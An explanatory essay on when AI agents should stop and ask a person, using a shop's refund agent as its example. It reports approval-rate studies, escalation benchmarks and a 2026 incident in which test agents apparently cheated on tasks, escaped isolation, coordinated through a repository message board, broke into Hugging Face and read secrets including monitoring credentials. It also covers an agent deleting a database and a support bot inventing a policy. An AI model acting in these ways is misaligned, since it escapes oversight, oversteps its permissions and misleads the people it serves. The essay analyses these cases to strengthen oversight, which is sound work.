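Users of coding agents approve almost every action they are asked about. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. Giri and Raina analysed a week of sessions in Kiro's command-line version, in which Kiro requested approval for 15.8% of its tool calls and users approved 97.1% of the requests. Users started 13.4% of those Kiro sessions, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions, with approvals switched off.

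A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read some requests closely, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

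The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system, and careful staff may catch more. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. Still, the decline during a session fits the experiments Bainbridge cited on how quickly attention fades, and a reviewer who catches one command in 20 hardly seems like a safeguard.

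Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Amazon is also moving routine approvals from people to software. In the feature that Giri and Raina describe, a user's rules can allow an action, block it or require asking the user, and a model reviews any action the rules do not cover. During a week of internal use, about 30% of actions went to the model, which referred about 2% of those to the user, or about six per thousand actions overall. These figures do not measure how many dangerous actions the model let through.

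On 1 December 2026, Amazon released a preview of a different approach, AWS Greenlight. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that customers turn their guidelines into strict rules, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within them. Such a proof would be very useful for a rule like the shop's £100 limit, because enforcement wouldn't depend on people who might tire of it. But the proof covers only the rule as written, so an agent could obey the limit and still refund £46 to the wrong customer.

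### Confirmation by a user who never tires

The strongest experimental result for human approval comes from a test by Wang, Alam and colleagues, which used a simulated user rather than a real one. The simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions and approved only those the task required. Each of the five models ran 27 sessions with this defence, and none of the 135 sessions ended in harm.

Confirmation can also stop useful work. With it, GPT-5.6-luna finished seven of its 27 tasks, a smaller share than without any defence. The researchers think the agent probably waited at the confirmation step, or the simulated user refused something the task needed. The other four models did not have this problem.

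| Model | Tasks finished with confirmation | Tasks finished without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7 of 27 (26%) | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17 of 27 (63%) | 143 of 250 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 154 of 234 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 of 27 (78%) | 120 of 234 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 of 27 (81%) | 134 of 234 (57%) |

The two columns come from different mixes of tasks, so they do not show that confirmation helps an agent finish. However, they suggest that GPT-5.6-luna's low figure reflects how that model handles a pause, so a shop should test its own model before adding a gate.

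The absence of harm is only partly reassuring, because the simulated user never tired, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios to get around their other technical defences, but did not do this for confirmation. A person who approves whatever the task requires can also approve a harmful step. For example, if the user has asked for working code, running the tests looks like part of the job, even when the tests would wipe a live database. In a separate analysis of 208 harmful sessions, the researchers found 63 in which harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it.

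An approver needs to see the facts that could make a requested action wrong. A request that reads "Refund £460 for damaged item?" gives a shop clerk little reason to refuse. The request should show the name on the card beside the name on the complaint, and the order number in the refund beside the one in the email. The harness should copy these from the original records, because the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier for a similar reason, so that they cannot sway the classifier towards a bad decision.

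### A thousand approvals or forty

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, 40 of them refunds, and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each approval. Approving every call would take 8.3 hours, which is more than the clerk's working day. Approving only the refunds would take 20 minutes, so the shop could hold even small ones for approval during the first few weeks, before relying on the £100 cap.

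Now suppose, pessimistically, that two of the day's actions are harmful. If the clerk catches a share d of the harmful actions she sees, and a share f of them reach her, the number missed each day is

2 × (1 − f × d).

If every call is gated (f = 1), the reviewer would miss one harmful action a day at 50% detection. At 95% detection, she would miss one every ten days, but few people could stay that accurate for 8.3 hours. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, she would miss about 1.7 a day.

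With only refunds gated, 95% detection is more plausible, and if both harmful actions are refunds, she again misses one every ten days. But if only one is, f falls to 0.5 and she misses 1.05 a day, slightly more than if she had checked everything at 50% detection. The narrow gate results in fewer misses only if more than about 53% of harmful actions pass through it (0.5 ÷ 0.95). All misses also count equally here, although a wrong draft that staff can discard matters far less than a mistaken £460 refund.

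The shorter queue should also help the clerk stay alert, because she has a reason to refuse one in 20 of its 40 requests, compared with one in 500 when the queue held 1,000.

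## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

The shop's £100 limit holds the £460 refund for the desk, but a £46 refund goes through even if the agent has picked the wrong customer's lamp. Holding every small refund would fill the clerk's queue with harmless requests. The shop therefore needs escalation triggers to pick out the doubtful cases. These are conditions that make the agent pause and ask a person.

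### Triggers from the agent and from software

An agent can raise a question itself when it is uncertain, lacks a fact or has conflicting instructions. A customer who bought two lamps may write only that her lamp is cracked. Another may forward a promotional email that offers refunds for 60 days, although the shop's policy allows only 30. Spotting these problems requires understanding the text, so a fixed rule would usually miss them.

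Software makes the agent stop and ask when a condition it can check becomes true, whatever the model has concluded. Typical conditions are a large amount, several errors in a row, or an unusual target such as a card in a stranger's name. Repeated errors need a trigger because some models keep retrying without success. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a run in which IBM's Granite 4 Small left a closing brace out of a tool call, then made 19 attempts to recover without fixing it. Trying something new after an error can be worse. The PocketOS agent deleted the database to get past a credential mismatch, and a harness that paused it at the mismatch might have prevented the deletion.

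The kind of question determines who should answer it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. For example, an agent should ask the customer which of her two lamps is broken, because only she knows. But only the shop can approve a refund on day 34, and if the agent asked the customer instead, she would be approving her own refund.

### When a question is worth its cost

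Suppose the agent is about to refund £400 for a bookcase, and p is the probability that the refund is a mistake. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L, where L is the loss from a mistake, here £400. If a clerk reviews the refund first, the shop always pays the review cost c, and it still loses L when the refund is wrong and she misses it. If she catches a share r of errors, asking costs on average

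c + p × (1 − r) × L.

This is less than p × L when

p × r × L > c, or p > c ÷ (r × L).

Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes of a clerk's time at £24 an hour, so c is £6.

| Loss from a mistake | Cost of review | Share of errors caught | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £6 | 90% | 1.7% |
| £400 | £6 | 50% | 3% |
| £46 | £6 | 90% | 14.5% |
| £400 | 20p | 13.6% | 0.4% |

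A less reliable reviewer raises the threshold because the same £6 prevents fewer losses. For the £46 lamp, a full review is worthwhile only if the agent is quite likely to be wrong, which supports letting small refunds through. The last row shows the 30-second approval from the previous section, assuming the clerk has the same detection rate as Anthropic's testers. Even that poor check covers its cost if one large refund in 250 is wrong, provided the extra requests don't make the clerk any less attentive.

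The shop has to estimate L and c itself. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of a review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate, and bases the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave. A wrong £46 refund could therefore cost much more than £46. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost of asking into delay, interruption and answering time, and counts the interruption even if the agent withdraws the question. The shop's £6 covers only the answering time.

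The rule also assumes that a review never turns a correct refund into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead models a senior agent that takes over the task and gets it right with probability q. When the junior agent has no remaining step costs, it should escalate only if p exceeds (1 − q) + c ÷ L. With q at 90% and the shop's figures for the bookcase, the threshold is 11.5%, almost seven times the threshold for a clerk who catches 90% of errors. Someone who starts afresh can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the clerk's review is more useful to the shop if she checks the proposed refund against the records.

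### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about two in every hundred refunds the agent gives a 2% chance of error are wrong. If the agent puts the chance of error at 1% for the bookcase refund when the true chance is 5%, it skips the review, and the expected cost is £20 instead of £8. If it puts the chance at 5% when the true chance is 0.5%, it asks for a review, and the expected cost is £6.20 instead of £2.

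DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that expected loss rises with the size of a systematic bias in either direction. They also tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, and found it too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models also differed widely in how much accuracy they required before acting. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while four of the eight models escalated half the time even when their accuracy was above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how much accuracy it required.

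Telling a model the costs of errors and escalation helps it decide when to escalate, especially if it reasons first. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 65% of cases at first and 87% once it had the cost ratio and more room to reason. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on worked examples made almost no mistakes, but only when the prompt supplied an accuracy figure. Without one, it made up an estimate and its score fell to about 84%. These are small models, and a cost ratio of four only requires them to recognise an error risk above 25%, compared with 1.7% for the bookcase.

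The shop would do better to estimate p from its own records, separately for each kind of request. It would need several hundred reviewed refunds to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, since 300 refunds would contain about three errors at 1% and nine at 3%. At 40 refunds a day, the shop would have enough after the opening weeks, when every refund goes to the clerk for approval.

### What too many questions cost

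If the agent asked for a full review of all 40 daily refunds, the clerk would need ten hours a day. Unnecessary questions would also leave the clerk less attentive to the necessary ones. If the clerk caught only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, a £6 review of the bookcase refund would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 30%.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how much they burden the user. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations and judged the one with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers. Questions that weren't worth asking made conversations tiring, but long questions did not. The study also tested limits of one to three questions per conversation, which saved users' attention but reduced performance by amounts that varied between models.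 A company that sets such a limit should make the agent hand off the case when it reaches the limit, since otherwise the agent will guess.

Many of the questions agents ask are of little use. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

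### What HiL-Bench measures

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents ask for what they need. It has 300 tasks, half of them coding and half writing SQL database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing facts, such as how short a "quick" pit stop is, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The agent can ask a simulated person, who gives the answer only if the question targets one of the gaps.

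Most gaps in a task become visible only once the agent starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in SQL tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most gaps.

The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

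Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that uncovers four of five gaps with 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives it an F1 score of 14.5%. This score gives equal weight to missed gaps and unnecessary questions, whereas the shop would weigh them by how much each costs.

The next table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every answer supplied and then when it had to ask.

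| Model | SQL, answers supplied | SQL, must ask | Coding, answers supplied | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The drop is steep partly because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap, and a typical SQL task has four gaps. A model with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39%, so most of its failures seem to come from questions it didn't ask. GPT-5.5, a later model, did best on the two kinds of task combined, at 29%. Its questions covered 53% of the gaps, and 53% of its questions targeted a gap.

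Trinh and colleagues also had a model classify records of more than 3,600 failed runs. OpenAI's models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs, and having the option to ask barely changed that. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was stuck. In 45% of the SQL failures where it pursued the wrong objective or invented information, it had recognised the problem and submitted an answer anyway, although this figure comes from only 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions, averaging 6.6 per SQL task. The simulated person rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague might answer, so the benchmark may understate how useful such questions are.

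Training can improve how agents ask questions. Researchers rewarded Qwen3 32B for each relevant question and for the share of gaps it uncovered, and penalised it for irrelevant questions. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

### Guessing instead of asking

Roig read 900 traces from three models and found a particularly misleading kind of guess. When a task asked for figures on a company that was not in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes found that the company was missing, then reported the figures of one with a similar name. At other times it stopped filtering by company and counted them all. The refund agent could make the same kind of guess when it can't find a customer's surname.

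A hint telling the model to inspect the database's structure first, and to answer zero for a missing company, raised its score from 52.9% to 87.5%. The two instructions were tested together, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone, but confusion over missing companies almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures involved missing status values, which the hint didn't mention. The shop can likewise write down what to do when no order matches, but it has to anticipate each case.

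A correct result doesn't prove that the agent knew what the user wanted. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs in which agents had to pick an item from an unclear request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. If the shop only counts correct refunds, it won't notice when the agent guessed and happened to be right.

More recent models still rarely ask. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where users left out the most detail, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents on mobile phones phrase their questions almost perfectly but often fail to recognise that they need to ask.

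Agents are especially unlikely to ask about limits that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing or blurring one kind of information at a time. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and stayed within the original limits on its actions.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Finished within the limits |
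|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so some of the unfinished work comes from agents that rightly stopped to ask. The researchers estimate that answers would raise success to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when the limits were missing, which implies that agents asked about missing limits in roughly one run in 25. The score of zero is harsh, since no agent can obey a rule it has never seen, but a new employee might check before opening a restricted file.

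How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs on the incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Sometimes giving the agent a way to ask is enough. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that industrial maintenance agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of 881 runs. When subordinate agents could question the agent in charge, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, with no extra work for people.

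### Saying "I would ask" and then acting

Pochampally shows why a buyer can be misled by describing an action to an agent and checking whether the model says it would ask first. The study gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and compared their choices with those of three computer-science students. The models would have acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted.

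All the models asked the user less often when they carried out the tasks themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but did so in only 4.2% of the matching tasks with tools. The tasks did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but the shop should still test its agent with working tools.

Written rules help a great deal. The three models that Pochampally tested were right in 97% to 100% of cases where a policy settled the matter. Wang, Alam and colleagues, however, found that restating a rule left most of the harm in place. The results probably differ because an agent can easily apply "ask if the order is more than 30 days old" when it can see the date, while "do not change live data" doesn't help an agent that hasn't realised that running the tests will change live data.

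### Warning the agent about a hazard

An agent can't ask about a danger it hasn't noticed. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful sessions. The agent never named the hazard before acting, although it quoted the evidence in 15 of them. A trigger that relies on the agent's own doubts would probably not have fired in any of these sessions.

The team's notes after each tool output can partly make up for this, and they worked better than restating a rule. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. The team also tried notes that left out the consequence or did not mention the hazard at all.

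| Note after each tool output | Sessions that ended in harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| The hazard without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

The neutral text made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the warning's content, not the interruption. Including the consequence also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note contained only the fact.

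In a second experiment, the researchers went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and let the same model choose again, five times for each change. They put a warning in either the first tool output or the last one before the step. In 53 sessions, each placement alone at least halved the harm. In 19 sessions only the early warning did so, and in six only the late one. Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend warning the agent at the moment of action, but these counts suggest that the agent should also be warned while it is still planning. With five repeats per change, the split between early and late is approximate.

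In another 42 sessions, the models took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no change halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. With such models, the software itself has to block the action.

The tools should therefore generate warnings from the records and include them in their output. When the agent looks up order 10428, the tool should return the order with a line such as "This order belongs to a different customer, and a refund will pay her £460." The refund tool should repeat the line before it sends any money. A database tool could report that a command will delete 1,206 live rows. If the tool can count the rows before the command runs, nobody has to foresee that a test suite will issue it.

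The experiments added warnings only where there was a real hazard, so they don't show how much harmless work false alarms would delay. The shop would get many false alarms, because customers often pay with a partner's card. If one mismatched name in five signals a real error, then under the threshold rule a £6 review is worthwhile for any mismatched refund above about £33. The harness should then hold the refund for the £46 lamp and ask the clerk, but for a £15 cushion it can show the agent the warning and let it decide.

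## Getting a warning or a request to a person who can act

Holding a doubtful refund only helps if somebody decides what to do with it. Suppose the furniture shop's harness holds the refund for the cracked lamp because the names don't match, and sends the question to a shared mailbox on Friday evening. Nobody opens the mailbox until Monday, when two clerks read the question and each assumes the other is handling it. The agent asked at the right moment, but the customer still has no refund or explanation.

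To avoid this, the shop has to settle six things before the agent asks its first question.

| Part of the escalation path | At the shop | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient with authority | The clerk on duty, who may approve or refuse a refund | Several people see the question and nobody answers it |
| A channel the agent cannot close | Tickets that only staff can mark as resolved | The queue looks empty while customers are still waiting |
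| A deadline | 15 minutes for a held payment | A ticket stays open for days and nobody counts as late |
| A default if nobody answers | The refund stays on hold | The outcome depends on how the software happens to treat silence |
| A second recipient | A manager, whom the harness alerts after 15 minutes | Decisions stop whenever the clerk is ill |
| A way in for customers and outsiders | A phone number that reaches staff without going through the agent | Complaints first appear in public |

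A person who is in the conversation still needs a working way to stop the agent or bring in someone who can. Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person failed. In 25 of the 42, a person was taking part in each exchange, and most often the agent carried on after the person objected. Users who regained control generally did so outside the conversation. One man was out when his Alexa speaker started blaring music at 2 am. He couldn't silence it from his phone, and it played until neighbours called the police, who unplugged it.

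Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software monitors that watch an agent as it works and either halt it or refer the matter to a person. Monitors are more necessary when the stakes are higher, the action is harder to reverse, or the agent can combine tools more freely. Partnership on AI also warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

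### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the tests. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a shared package repository that OpenAI ran internally. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the repository became a message board, which Wang, Alam and colleagues later imitated in their experiment. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of warnings.

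| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team, which OpenAI does not name | No response that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool's alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
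| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had put the repository out of service | Incident responders | They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the repository's accounts | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
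| 20 July | Hugging Face's reply to a request to cancel stolen credentials | OpenAI's responders | Both companies realised they were probably investigating the same event |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. From 11 to 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

All three alerts from monitoring software came at a weekend, and somebody responded each time. The responders on 27 June learned about the message board, but eight days later, according to OpenAI, its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident detection and response. They had a broken repository and clear evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the repository, which deleted the message board as a side effect. On 8 July, an agent that didn't think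 it could solve its task set up another message board.

The leaders could have seen a pattern if someone had attached the May and June observations to the July incident. A responder who knew only about the outage had no particular reason to ask whether the agents would start communicating again.

OpenAI's way of classifying incidents probably made this harder. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". A security responder checks whether an intruder has got in, and on 27 June the finding was reassuring because the scanning came from OpenAI's own test. A researcher who studies how models depart from their instructions might have worried more about why agents with separate tasks were exchanging messages. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not fit neatly into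 its safety or security categories and may need several specialist teams.

The advice of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems, and a team that stopped every test that set off an alarm would finish few of them. But the responders had also found the agents using the repository to move through the network, which was harder to explain as part of the exercise. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, changes "could" to "should" and lists weaknesses in escalation among the causes.

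This account of who knew what is mostly OpenAI's. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's investigation process from their review (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A fuller record may come from the courts or from state governments. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

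### Two investigations of one event

Hugging Face's first account of its intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says that software detected the attack by correlating security signals. The company's later report, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says that several layers of its security software produced signals during the attack but nothing raised their priority enough. Both can be true if the correlation came only after the attackers had been inside for days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

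When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried it out but not which model the agent ran on. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to the technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the contact a day earlier, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI made contact as a customer worried about its own data, and neither company had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's tests.

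OpenAI and Hugging Face learned by accident that each held evidence the other needed. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's repository.

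A faster exchange after 16 July would have changed little for Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July. The delay mattered more to OpenAI, whose agents were still active on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI could have prevented this if it had recognised its agents on 17 July and stopped them. A company is more likely to recognise its agents if it publishes an address for reports about what they do and has someone compare each report with the agents' logs. Hugging Face's records would have been much more useful to OpenAI than its public announcement was.

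### Warnings to executives

Some warnings reportedly did reach people with authority. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

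The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollections would be, though the employees are anonymous. The published extract describes a general concern about monitoring and does not indicate that the two employees knew about the message board. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them.

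These two employees' emails arrived and got an answer, so a better channel would not have helped. They needed a rule, agreed before anyone had a release date to protect, for how serious a gap in monitoring had to be to delay a test. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a process makes a warning easier to send and trace and puts the executives' decision on the record, but they can still reject the warning.

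### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It now uses software to check its models' actions and their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and is specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

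On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If such a rule had covered that alert, and the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

The rule would have been less certain to help on 27 June, because it requires responders to pause when they are unsure, and that day they had an explanation that satisfied them. Whether they would have paused depends on what "false positive" means. A responder might reasonably use the term for an intruder alert that turns out to have been triggered by the company's own test. To close that gap, the rule would have to name the behaviour that requires a pause, whoever is responsible for it. OpenAI is drafting such triggers, including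 for attempts to get past a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot these behaviours while investigating the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar problem. In June, even a warning two weeks before the breach was not enough to prevent it.

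The incident also shows why an agent must not be able to shut off the channel used to report on it. The secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's monitoring tool, and anyone who holds a sensor's credentials may be able to interfere with what it reports. The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it let the refund agent use an account that can resolve tickets or change who receives alerts.

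### Agents with nobody to ask

Some of the agents had doubts about what they were doing but had no way to contact a person. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test at the centre of the incident, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that couldn't do its task could keep trying or ask other agents, and many did both.

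One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task did not cover another company's real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. It had stopped at a doubtful step and waited for approval, roughly as the previous section recommends, but the approval came from an agent that had no authority to give it.

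Other agents that found the board declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Any of these refusals could have served as a warning if the agents had had a way to reach staff. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, but that will help only if someone receives the question. In the shop, the harness should accept approvals only from a staff account and send the agent's reports of impossible tasks to the same queue as its other questions.

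### Cursor's "Sam"

Customers need a way to reach a person when an agent confidently gives a wrong answer. In 2025, Cursor, whose coding agent later deleted PocketOS's database, had an AI agent answering customers under the name "Sam". When some customers asked about a login bug, Sam told them it was expected behaviour under a policy limiting each subscription to one device, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Cursor had no such policy. The answer came through the official support channel, so customers took it as a statement from the company. They complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

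Sam's reply blocked two escalations. The company needed to hear about a software fault, but the agent had explained it away. The customers might have asked for a person, but they thought they had already heard from one and that the decision was final. An escalation trigger based on the agent's own uncertainty might not have fired either.

The shop could guard against this with checks outside the model. The harness could hold any reply that mentions a policy unless the wording matches a page the shop has published. It could also alert a member of staff when, say, five customers describe the same problem within an hour, regardless of how the agent answered them. Each message should say that an AI wrote it and how to reach a person. The drawback is that some customers will go straight to the staff with questions the agent could have settled.

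People who never used the agent are in a harder position. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to see what it could do. It couldn't restore the place afterwards. The person who lost the place had no dealings with the agent or its user, so a "talk to a human" button in the agent's chat window wouldn't have helped them.

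Outsiders sometimes get a company's attention only through the press. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. According to the Chinese summary of the New York Times article, independent researchers also found flaws that exposed OpenAI's source code and its users' chats, and the company at first gave their reports little attention. OpenAI's spokesperson disputes this and says the company acts immediately on such reports.

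These cases do not show how often customers fail to reach staff, because someone who gives up on a £46 refund rarely appears in the news or an incident database. The shop can measure this by counting how many customers ask for a person and how many get a reply from one, and by timing how long the replies take.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention when a company uses software alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The company normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request. An automatic loan refusal would qualify, but a refused refund for a lamp probably would not. A month would also be too long to wait for a response about a refund.

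The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. An organisation that uses one must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and the system's design must let them intervene or stop it. This comes close to requiring the named recipient in the first row of the table above. But the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the furniture shop will mostly have to set its own standard.

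### How many cases one clerk can take

Naming a person to receive cases helps little if that person has too many of them. Suppose the shop now lets its agent answer all customer email and refer the difficult cases to one clerk, who resolves an average of 12 an hour. She can fall behind even if fewer than 12 arrive in an average hour.

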